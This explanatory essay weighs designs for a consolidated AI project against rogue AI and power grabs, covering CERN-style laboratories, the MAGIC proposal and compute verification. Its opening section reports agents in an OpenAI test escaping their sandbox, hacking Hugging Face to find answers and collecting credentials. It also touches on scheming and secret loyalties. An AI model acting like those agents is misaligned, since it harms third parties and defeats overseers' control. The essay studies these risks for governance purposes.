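# Governing a consolidated AI project: designs against rogue AI and against power grabs

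## Why fewer AI projects could lower one danger and raise another

A consolidated AI project is one organisation, or a tightly bound group of organisations, that does most or all of the leading AI development in its area. No such project exists. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, compete to build the strongest AI systems. Various proposals would replace some or all of that competition with a joint project under a government, a group of governments or a new kind of company. Supporters expect this to reduce haste and accidents, while critics worry about whoever ends up in charge.

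A current AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A training run is the computation that produces or improves the weights, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Training runs need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Several developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but a common one is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people.

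Consolidating AI development into fewer projects affects two dangers. The first is a rogue AI, which is misaligned (it pursues aims its developers did not intend) and escapes their control. The second is a power grab, in which a person, small group, company or state uses control of advanced AI to gain power that no one else can check. The AI may do exactly what its owner wants, so better engineering alone does not remove this second danger.

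Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, copies that act on a computer by themselves, in environments that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that could not solve their tasks found a way out, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) likewise describes a coordinated hack over several days. The agents were after a test result, and OpenAI began to stop the test runs once an alert exposed the activity. But no human had directed the attack, and *OpenAI saw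 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

### What one project would change

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025) compares having one AGI project with having several. By centralising, they mean merging all existing projects or closing all but the leader. "Western" mostly means American, because they expect no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China. They examine how centralising would affect racing among Western developers, racing with China, security against theft and the concentration of power.

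Western AI companies racing each other have reason to move fast and neglect safety, and merging them would fairly clearly remove most of that reason. Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller safety gain than this suggests, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation could slow several companies at once without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals have an incentive to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and offer safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

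People disagree about whether that upward push exists in practice. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, the note's version on the forum LessWrong, one critic reported seeing no race to the top on safety and little sharing of safety research that companies could apply to their products. The critic later added that they and many others had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied. One author accepted this as a small piece of evidence against relying on customers, but doubted that a government-led project would do much better by default.

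Merging American AI projects might ease the race with China by increasing the American lead. A merged project would pool its predecessors' chips and might move faster. A larger lead would then give the United States less reason to hurry, and time to pause around the point where AI passes human level. But China might respond by centralising and speeding up too, or by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also lose its extra speed to bureaucracy and reduced innovation. And politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause, however large the lead. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect unclear, though their best guess is that the race would intensify. Much depends on the motive for the merger. A commenter pointed out that a government might centralise to make AI safe, and one of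 the authors agreed that this would make a difference but thought it much less likely.

Merging AI projects could also make theft either harder or easier. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on them and probably closer access to government protection. But some risks grow with the number of people and buildings. In the LessWrong discussion, one author gave the example of three laboratories with 100 employees each being replaced by a national project with 1,000, any of whom could leak or spy. A single project might also attract more serious attacks, and earlier ones. One commenter objected that a fair comparison holds the AI's capability fixed, because a model of a given strength is equally worth stealing whoever owns it, and a merged project would guard it better. The authors replied that the merger itself is a signal. If the United States puts all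 its resources into one project, China has more reason to believe that AGI is decisive and that the United States intends to dominate. This seems plausible for an openly national project, but less so for one that China had a share in.

They expect the clearest harm to come from the concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects. It would also have no competitors, who are the people best placed to expose malpractice, including secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions trained into an AI to serve one person or group. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world's capabilities would fall further behind. It would also grow closer to the government, because the President would not have to divide his limited attention among several projects. Having several projects would preserve more independent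 centres of power.

Having several projects also carries risks of concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson note that fierce competition could help a chief executive justify skipping the checks that would catch a secret loyalty. Several companies can also hold a great deal of power between them. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a handful of private firms now decide who may work at the frontier. His example is a policy under which Anthropic, another American developer, could silently degrade its product's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Researchers protested and Anthropic reversed course. Konwinski takes the case as a sign that the company already saw itself as a governor of the technology. It is also a small example of outside experts correcting a developer, which would be harder with a single closed project.

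A project could have built-in limits. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its charter could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. One version would confine the project to the large initial training runs and safety testing, and leave everything else to outside firms. Hadshar and Davidson consider all such limits weaker than real competitors. A company that ignores its rivals loses business, whereas a monopoly's limits are only a policy that can be changed. They ask what, specifically, would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and report that they had seen no plan nearly robust enough.

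They find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but guess that it is probably net bad because it concentrates power. They say they could be wrong if only one project can be made secure enough, if regulation of several companies would fail, or if China lacks the chips to respond. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

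They also don't accept that a merger is inevitable. The rising cost of training runs favours fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for a second developer. Governments can get involved through contracts and partnerships without a merger. If one developer pulls ahead of everyone else, a regulator could make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one, which would cap its lead.

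### The case for a single project

The main criticism in the LessWrong discussion was that the note had left out a separate reason for having fewer projects, one that would hold even without any racing. The critic compares each attempt to build AGI to a draw from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. If each draw carries a probability *p* of a misaligned system, and the draws are independent, the probability of at least one in *n* draws is

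1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5 per cent, the critic's illustrative figure, one project carries a 5 per cent risk, three together carry about 14 per cent and six about 26 per cent. The argument also needs the premise that one misaligned system would outweigh the aligned ones. The critic supports this by claiming that attack is easier than defence where human survival and control are at stake, so an aligned system built three months earlier would offer little protection.

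The formula probably overstates what a merger would gain, because companies that use similar training methods are likely to make similar mistakes, so their failures are not independent. More attempts also mean more chances to learn how to build a safe system. One author made a similar point in a reply, saying that a single responsible laboratory could discover a way to align AI, or produce convincing evidence of danger that changes how everyone else behaves. He would rather have five projects of which two have solved the problem than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. He also conceded that the balance could reverse once AI is superhuman and can design world-ending weapons. In a later comment, one author wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

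The two sides are closer on pausing. If researchers in a single project saw early signs that a model was scheming, meaning that it hid its real aims from its developers, they could stop and investigate. Anyone who wanted a halt would have fewer people to convince. One of the authors agreed that one project is potentially a lot easier to stop than many. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs, but other companies didn't have to do the same, and OpenAI expects outside models, including some open to anyone, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A different commenter thought that centralising would slow AI progress massively in any case. Hadshar and Davidson had counted bureaucracy as a drawback because it could shrink the lead over China, but the delay would benefit someone who wants more time for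 safety research.

The critic's third argument concerns theft and also uses invented numbers. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a merged project. If there are three separate projects, the attacker has to divide the effort, so the chance falls to 33 per cent for each, but the chance of at least one successful theft rises to about 70 per cent. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance of theft from each would have to be about 21 per cent. One of the authors replied that this comparison matters less than whether several projects can each reach an adequate standard, and expected that the US government could protect two to five projects very strongly. Neither side offers evidence on whether several projects could each be made secure enough, though the answer would settle much of the disagreement.

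Another commenter argued that who controls the project matters only if humans still control the AI. Someone who thinks an AI takeover likely should therefore care mostly about the quality of the project that develops advanced AI first, and should prefer almost any human group in charge to none. Hadshar and Davidson had put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and said that they had not modelled the trade-off. They replied that their estimate is lower than many people's and higher than many others', and that even a much higher one would not settle whether centralising is better. Centralising might worsen the race with China and so raise the risk of takeover, while regulation and competition on safety might limit the domestic race. They also do not find it obvious that rule by a human dictator is better than rule by an AI.

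The reply shows that a high estimate of the chance of AI takeover does not settle the question. The estimate still matters, because the verdict rests on the concentration of power, and that reason loses weight as takeover becomes more likely. During the original exchange, one author said there was basically no empirical evidence of AI seeking power by default. OpenAI has since reported that some agents in the July 2026 incident stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the group. That is some way short of a takeover attempt, but it makes a confident low estimate harder to defend.

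### When the project becomes the government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note that its author describes as closer to work in progress, considers the extreme case of concentrated power. Suppose that developers can make an AGI follow instructions. Somebody must decide whose instructions it follows, and the most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would have the final say wherever the AI's written rules are unclear or need changing. Suppose also that AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, soon follows. The project might then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. This would make it a de facto world government, able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and block every rival system. It could also give up this power,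 for instance by publishing the AI's weights, but that decision would be the project's own.

The argument depends on how fast and how long AI progress would accelerate, and on how far the project could do without outside suppliers, all of which is unknown. Forethought claims only that current evidence cannot rule out the extreme case. A private company is the least likely to reach that case, because its own government has far greater force and can watch it or take it over. A government project has no higher authority above it, but other states could still threaten war or withhold essential parts for chip manufacturing until they received the model weights. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain from outside, since it could include the whole chip supply chain, but if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought counts this internal check in favour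 of a consortium.

States left out of the project would have reason to act before it became too strong to resist. They might steal model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project's facilities. Consolidation would then have recreated between countries the race it was supposed to end. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* attributes most of the gains from such a project to combining a monopoly on AGI development with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. It adds that outsiders should benefit enough that they don't want to steal or race.

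Any design for a consolidated project therefore has to answer four questions.

1. Can it stop a misaligned model? Somebody has to notice the problem, have the authority to halt the model and receive the warning in time. At OpenAI an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was.

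2. Can it stop its own leaders? People whom the leaders cannot dismiss or deceive must be able to block an order. An emergency brake in the hands of one director helps against a rogue AI, and gives that director one more power to abuse.

3. Can it stop its host state, the country on whose territory its staff, data centres or headquarters lie? A government can send police or soldiers into a data centre whatever the project's charter says.

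4. Can it keep outsiders from racing or stealing? Guards and secrecy make theft harder, but they do nothing to reduce the motive. Excluded states need a reason to believe that they will share in the benefits and keep their sovereignty, and that belief has to survive the moment when the project no longer needs their cooperation.

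## CERN as a template for a joint AI laboratory

Many proposals for a joint AI project use CERN as a model. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs particle accelerators on the border between Switzerland and France. After the Second World War, no Western European country could match American or Soviet physics alone, so twelve of them pooled their money and scientists. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, says this pooling allowed work on a scale that no member could have reached alone, and that organisations in molecular biology and astronomy later drew on CERN's design. A mid-sized country trying to train a leading AI model today faces a similar shortage of money and equipment.

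### How CERN works

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which its members amended in 1971, limits it to pure, fundamental research and closely related work. The treaty bars CERN from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Because CERN did no weapons work and kept no secrets, members had little reason to fear one another's access to the laboratory.

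A state outside the founding group can join only if every existing member agrees. Each member chooses which research programmes to join, but must join at least one of the basic ones. It pays only for the programmes it joins and, for most decisions, votes only on those. Each state sends up to two delegates to the governing Council and has one vote there, whatever its size. The majority required depends on the decision.

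| Decision | Majority required |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | More than half of the states present and voting |
| Programme budgets | Two-thirds of the states present and voting |
| New programmes, the scale of contributions, appointing or dismissing a Director-General, expelling a member that breaks its obligations | Two-thirds of all member states |
| Admitting a new state | All member states |
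| Amending the convention | Written acceptance by all member states |

The CERN Council aims in practice for a consensus as close to unanimity as possible, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. It appoints a Director-General, usually for five years, to run the laboratory. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from a government.

Every three years the Council sets a scale of contributions based on each member's average national income over the latest three years, and it can cap any one member's share of a programme. Large economies pay far more than small ones but have the same single vote. A member whose arrears exceed two years' contributions normally loses its vote. No member could leave during the treaty's first seven years. A member can now give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year, unless it has not yet completed a programme's minimum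 period of participation.

CERN also needs agreements with its host states. A 1955 agreement defines its status in Switzerland, and a 1965 agreement, revised in 1972, defines its status in France, according to a later protocol published on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl (2007). When CERN gained this protocol, it explained that until then only the host states had officially granted it basic capacities such as making contracts and owning property. The protocol also gave CERN immunity from national jurisdiction. CERN leases land from both hosts, and in 2016 it signed an agreement with them that lets emergency services reach the site faster, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Signing of the agreement between Switzerland, France and CERN on mutual support* (2016). A host government would gain little by seizing a particle accelerator, so these arrangements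 have never been tested against the temptation that a very capable AI would create.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

People use "CERN for AI" to mean different projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a shared computing cluster, possibly with its own chip factories, that could serve any large AI research project. It also describes two narrower versions, a "CERN for AI for Good" that would work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and a "CERN for AI Safety" that would study how to understand and control AI systems. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, calls for merging the leading AI efforts into a single secure and transparent one, which is much closer to a consolidated project. His merger would reduce the number of developers, while a shared cluster would leave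 it unchanged or raise it.

*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American policy research institute RAND, starts from this confusion. It reviews CERN's history, sorts the existing visions into five concepts, and proposes using Porter's five forces to compare their value and the obstacles to each. Companies use this tool to judge how hard it will be to make money in an industry. The five forces are rivalry between existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the substitutes that customers could turn to, the bargaining power of suppliers, and the bargaining power of customers.

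A joint laboratory would be harder to make work in AI than in particle physics. CERN's users are physicists with few other places to go. A joint laboratory that sold AI models would compete with richer companies, depend on a few makers of advanced chips and serve customers who could switch to an American or Chinese product. A laboratory devoted to safety research would face less of this pressure, because its findings keep their value when other developers use them.

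The five forces are a poor guide to danger, though. A project with no rivals, no possible entrants and no dependence on suppliers or customers would score very well, but it would also lack most of the outside checks that could stop a power grab.

### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a detailed plan for a publicly controlled European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The laboratory is meant to eventually be capable of advancing the most powerful systems in the world. At least a quarter of its computing and staff budget would go to basic research on reliability, including methods for working out what happens inside a model. Other programmes would train large models, build applications such as cyber defence, and design hardware.

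The internal organisation is modelled more on ARPA, the American defence research agency that built the forerunner of the internet, than on CERN. Programme Directors would spend three months defending a plan before outside experts. Those who succeeded would have five to seven years and wide freedom to award grants and choose partners.

The legal form also differs from CERN's, mainly for speed. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* traces CERN back to a speech by the physicist Louis de Broglie in December 1949. The convention took effect nearly five years later, in September 1954. Petropoulos and colleagues consider that too slow for AI. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership already available under EU law. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers, was running ten months after it was proposed. The form permits private funding, commercial work and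 competitive salaries. They also see EuroHPC as a warning, because it imposed restrictive hiring rules on itself and had only 36 staff after missing its recruitment target.

A Joint Undertaking has a disadvantage for members outside the EU. The blueprint proposes including Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, as equal partners. But Britain takes part in EuroHPC through its association with an EU research programme, whereas every member of CERN is a party to the same treaty. A non-EU founder would probably want firmer guarantees than association provides before paying for data centres outside its own territory.

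Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and receive only cloud products and less sensitive research. Major changes, including admitting new members, could require separate supermajorities of all full members and of the founding members, so that later members could not outvote the founders on the laboratory's purpose. The board could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access to technology or expel it for serious breaches, such as sharing technology without permission.

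#### Who decides

A board of political representatives, one from each member state, would head the laboratory, possibly with a seat for the European Commission to break ties. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists because, they argue, AI is already political and a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. Votes could depend partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Weighting votes this way departs from CERN's rule of one state, one vote, and gives the biggest contributors more say over a technology that they might want for themselves.

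The board would appoint and could replace the Executive Director, and it would approve important decisions to train or release larger models. Two expert bodies would assist it. A Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory and publish some of its findings. A Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger models and releases, and check whether staff followed the safety rules.

These bodies could make a power grab harder, since the auditors would not answer to the Executive Director, whom the governments could dismiss. They would be a weaker check on the Executive Director from day to day. The governments would receive quarterly reports and stay out of operations. The Executive Director could overrule and dismiss the other directors, including the Director of Security, who would share responsibility for enforcing the safety rules. The blueprint gives neither expert board an explicit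 power to halt a training run. If a model began to misbehave between board meetings, the management that had decided to train it would in practice also decide whether to stop it.

The blueprint expects governance to need tightening as models improve, so it proposes a Responsible Governance Plan. The plan would list in advance the capabilities that trigger new checks, so that nobody has to invent the checks under pressure. This is one of the blueprint's better ideas, but the text is inconsistent about who must agree. One passage leaves final approval to the governments' board. Another also requires the Executive Director's consent, which is clearly less safe because the Director could then block stricter oversight of the laboratory.

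#### Security, benefits and money

Sensitive work would happen in a central facility with its own staff and very few outside collaborators. Less sensitive programmes could spread across universities and companies in many countries, which would give more governments a local reason to support the project.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes three stages for sharing models. At first the laboratory would publish its models for anyone to use. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved companies, which would build products and help pay for research. If models became still more dangerous, it would keep the weights and sell access to models it ran itself. At that stage the laboratory would have abandoned CERN's commitment to publish and would resemble today's AI companies, except that governments would own it.

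Income from licences and spare computing capacity could pay for further research or go back to the members. Another of the think tank's papers, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, suggests a shareholder system that pays dividends and gives participating countries and companies access to datasets. These arrangements reward those who join. A country left outside would get the openly published models but not the most valuable systems, which the laboratory would stop publishing.

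The budget is €30–35 billion for the first three years, of which about €25 billion would pay for data centres. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* puts the total at about a third of the EU's seven-year research programme. This is modest for the AI industry. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice the laboratory's three-year budget, and AI companies have raised their spending since. The think tank responds that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with comparatively few resources, produced strong models by improving its training methods. Better methods help a newcomer catch up, but richer rivals can copy them and run them on more chips. The laboratory's own chips would last only about four years on average, so it would soon need more money to replace them.

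The think tank hopes that the upfront money will be secure, and cites CERN's members as having committed for at least seven years. The convention supports this less than it seems to, because the seven years ran from the treaty's entry into force in 1954, so the general bar on leaving expired in 1961. The Council can still hold members longer by setting a minimum period for a particular programme. An AI laboratory would need to copy this programme rule to secure lasting commitments.

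### A laboratory for countries between the superpowers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) makes a similar case for countries well beyond Europe. It addresses "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills and resources. It puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, the Chinese share at 15 and the EU's at 5.

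On this account, countries that cannot build leading models face a bad choice. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can take their data, restrict the service or keep the best capabilities for itself. If they don't, they fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. The authors propose that the bridge powers pool their resources, including compute, specialised data and the first, most expensive stage of training. They also see a market for reliable AI in industries that will not adopt systems they cannot control, and think that countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to serve it.

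Their figures show how hard this would be. If the United States and China hold 90 per cent of AI compute, all other countries combined hold 10 per cent, less than a seventh of the American share. Martinet and colleagues think existing and planned capacity will likely be enough to train a frontier model within a few years, but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who grew up in those other countries and now work for American companies, and the plan depends on persuading some of them to return.

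The strongest argument for the project is that it would defend against concentrated power. A third group with its own models would be harder to coerce, and its members could watch one another. But the project is meant to keep up with or even surpass the frontier, so if it succeeded, American and Chinese developers would have one more rival to stay ahead of.

### What the EU has built so far

The phrase "CERN for AI" entered official European politics through Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. *CERN for AI*, the first report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites her pledge to set up a European AI Research Council on CERN's approach. The Commission followed up in November 2025 by launching a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE is a virtual institute that coordinates funding, computing time, data and training for scientists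 who use or study AI. It has no laboratory of its own in which a joint staff trains leading models. Separately, the EU supports AI factories and plans larger AI gigafactories to supply shared compute.

Critics think the Commission's AI initiatives resemble CERN only in name. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* contrasts them with the binding treaty that allowed CERN to grow from a modest research facility. A treaty obliges governments to pay and gives them a vote, while a programme inside the EU's research budget can shrink or disappear when the budget changes. The Centre for Future Generations objects that the AI factories are too small. When the Centre wrote its blueprint, investment in any one factory's computers was capped at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 leading chips, while American companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

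RAISE may help European scientists a good deal, but it has hardly begun to govern the most dangerous AI, because it doesn't train frontier models or reduce the number of companies that do.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Openness made CERN easy to govern. Everybody received the results, so members had little to gain by stealing them or dominating the Council. An AI laboratory could publish its safety research on the same terms, though some of it would also help people build stronger models. It could not safely publish the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon. Once the laboratory kept anything secret, members would have to vote on who could see it, which would give them a reason to compete for control of those votes.

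The ban on military work would be just as hard to transfer. CERN's members gave up almost nothing by accepting it, because a particle accelerator has little direct use in war. But a general-purpose AI model that finds weaknesses in software can be used to defend a hospital's systems or to attack them. The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint counts security among the project's main aims and includes a cyber defence programme, while accepting that others could use the programme's results for attacks. CERN's members may also withhold any information if they think disclosing it would harm their security. That exception seldom matters in physics, but in an AI project a member could use it to withhold the discoveries that the others most need to know about.

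CERN's founders also had social advantages. Most were Western Europeans who shared a discipline, and they included Nobel laureates who could enlist friendly diplomats. The physics magazine CERN Courier argues that new global bodies will have to span many more countries and cultures, overcome technological nationalism and deal with possible capture by multinational companies. The last problem is acute in AI because private companies already employ much of the talent and own the leading models, whereas CERN never had to persuade a commercial rival to close its accelerator.

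A European or bridge-power laboratory would also leave every existing developer free to continue, unlike a project with exclusive rights to advanced AI. Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that the world needs several centres of innovation. Having several centres is a reasonable answer to the concentration of power, but the safety argument favours having few projects. In the urn example, where each project carries a 5 per cent risk, a fourth project raises the total risk from about 14 to about 19 per cent.

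The laboratory could still make up for the risk it adds if its research made every project less dangerous. On the same invented figures, four projects are as safe as three if the risk from each falls from 5 to about 3.8 per cent, a reduction of about a quarter. Open research on reliability might achieve that, if companies used it. A laboratory that did only safety research and trained no frontier models would not add this risk, so that version of the CERN idea has the clearest benefit against rogue AI. But it would do less to protect its members from dependence on foreign models.

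Some critics think any joint laboratory comes too early. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong memo whose author prefers an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, mainly argues that political agreement should come first and give the technical work its purpose. The memo cites the protection of the ozone layer, where governments first agreed on a framework, the Vienna Convention, and then on controls under the Montreal Protocol, which they tightened as experts reviewed the evidence. Its author would gladly support joint development if it came with a credible pause and brought DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into a single project.

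## A single permitted project and a ban on rivals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty to create MAGIC, the only institution in the world that would be permitted to develop advanced AI. Every signatory would ban all other advanced AI development on its territory. If other developers were free to continue, a joint laboratory would add one more project to the race.

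Proponents want the ban to apply before a dangerous model exists. A system might gain new abilities quickly during training, so an audit of the finished model could come too late. A 2023 opinion piece in TIME compares the ban to the rules for research on lethal pathogens, which governments forbid or confine to high-security laboratories while most drug research continues under ordinary regulation.

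### How MAGIC would work

The treaty would set two thresholds for the size of a training run. National authorities would monitor and audit developers whose runs exceed the lower one, and only MAGIC could exceed the higher one. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP for the higher threshold. Miotti (2023) proposes the same figure in *Taking control* and describes it as around the size of ChatGPT. He would also require a company working between the thresholds to give a regulator positive evidence that its model is safe. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection could carry on as before.

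MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and only then move on to more capable models. If they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Scientific findings cost almost nothing to copy, so every signatory could have them. General-purpose systems would come later, and the signatories would then share the profits.

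The facility would be disconnected from the internet and located somewhere politically neutral, perhaps Singapore. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo strict background checks and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar work after they left. Miotti also wants an emergency system that could halt any dangerous training run or withdraw a model from use, and regular drills to test it. In one drill, officials would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

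Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether governments would agree to the proposal or what laws would enforce the ban. They also set no voting rule and do not say who would appoint MAGIC's director. The proposal is therefore fairly specific about preventing a rogue AI but gives very little basis for judging the risk of a power grab.

### A looser rule on outside training

The philosopher William MacAskill's draft treaty, published as Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), has a weaker form of exclusivity. Its members would form a US-led coalition, with votes weighted by investment. A member country could allow a training run above 10^27 FLOP outside the project only if the project approved the run and the developer accepted oversight to verify that it was not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research and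 development.

The limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and a company could still exceed it with the project's agreement, for example to train a very large model for medicine. MacAskill's summary of the plan is stricter than his treaty text, since it would have members ban all frontier training outside the project.

The condition about AI research makes sense because a model that could do such research might let an outsider overtake the project, or find methods that need far fewer chips. But it is hard to apply, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. For that reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limiting computation, though they too would prefer to limit capabilities. MacAskill's overseers would probably have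 to test the model repeatedly during training and be ready to stop the training.

### Checking that nobody else is training

MAGIC would rely first on cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs. Signatories would require these companies to refuse any run above the limit. This rule would not cover developers who own their chips, so the signatories would also keep a directory of advanced chips and control their export.

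Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give a much fuller account of inspection. Their draft treaty permits no joint project for now, but a consortium could use the same checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the general method. Because nobody understands AI well enough to ban "dangerous AI" directly, inspectors look for large training runs as a proxy. They set aside the chips that could not support such a run, then verify what the rest are doing.

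Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have anything to register. Countries would update the register every 90 days. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors.

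Inspectors would then monitor the registered data centres through cameras, visits and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could rerun a declared computation to check that the operator had described it truthfully. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables could limit a data centre to running existing models.

Developers would also have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it started, and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing.

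How well the ban can be enforced depends on the compute limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. MAGIC's limit is therefore low enough that someone could break it with a cluster that inspectors might never find. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the same cluster 32 years, and even 100,000 chips would need almost four months. MacAskill's limit would be much easier to police, but it would let outsiders build much more powerful models.

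Inspectors also need to enter undeclared sites. The draft treaty gives them access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the treaty's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, must approve each such inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state has no right to refuse this kind of inspection, although no member has ever requested one.

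### Why a fixed limit loses force

A FLOP limit restricts computation, but the danger comes from what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before.

Suppose the limit is *L* and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. A smaller run of size *C* will produce a model as capable as a run at the limit produced when the treaty began after

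*t* = ln(*L*/*C*) / ln(*g*) years.

With a limit of 10^27 FLOP and a threefold yearly gain, a run of 10^26 FLOP reaches that level after ln(10)/ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years. The table shows the delay for other run sizes. It includes twofold and tenfold gains as illustrations because the true rate is uncertain.

| Size of the run | Twofold yearly gain | Threefold yearly gain | Tenfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
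| Half the limit | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| A tenth | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| A hundredth | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| A thousandth | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |

The draft treaty requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP and bans runs starting at 10^24. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, an unmonitored run just below the lower threshold would match a currently banned one after 4.2 years. That unmonitored run would take about a week on 16 H100s.

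Progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, nearly two years of average progress in one step. But some of the most important improvements have different effects in small and large training runs, so a small developer may not get the full average gain.

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to do. MacAskill would also let the project change the limit. But to keep pace with a threefold annual gain, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall within five years to about 4 × 10^21, an amount of computation that 16 H100s can complete in three days. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Letting the project set the limit also creates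 a conflict of interest, because the project could lower it to hold back competitors and justify the change with secret research that outsiders could not check.

The alternative is to restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify such a ban. It cites an analysis which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size, so most of the 28 mechanisms Scher lists rely on evidence from people and organisations. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and automatic review of companies' code.

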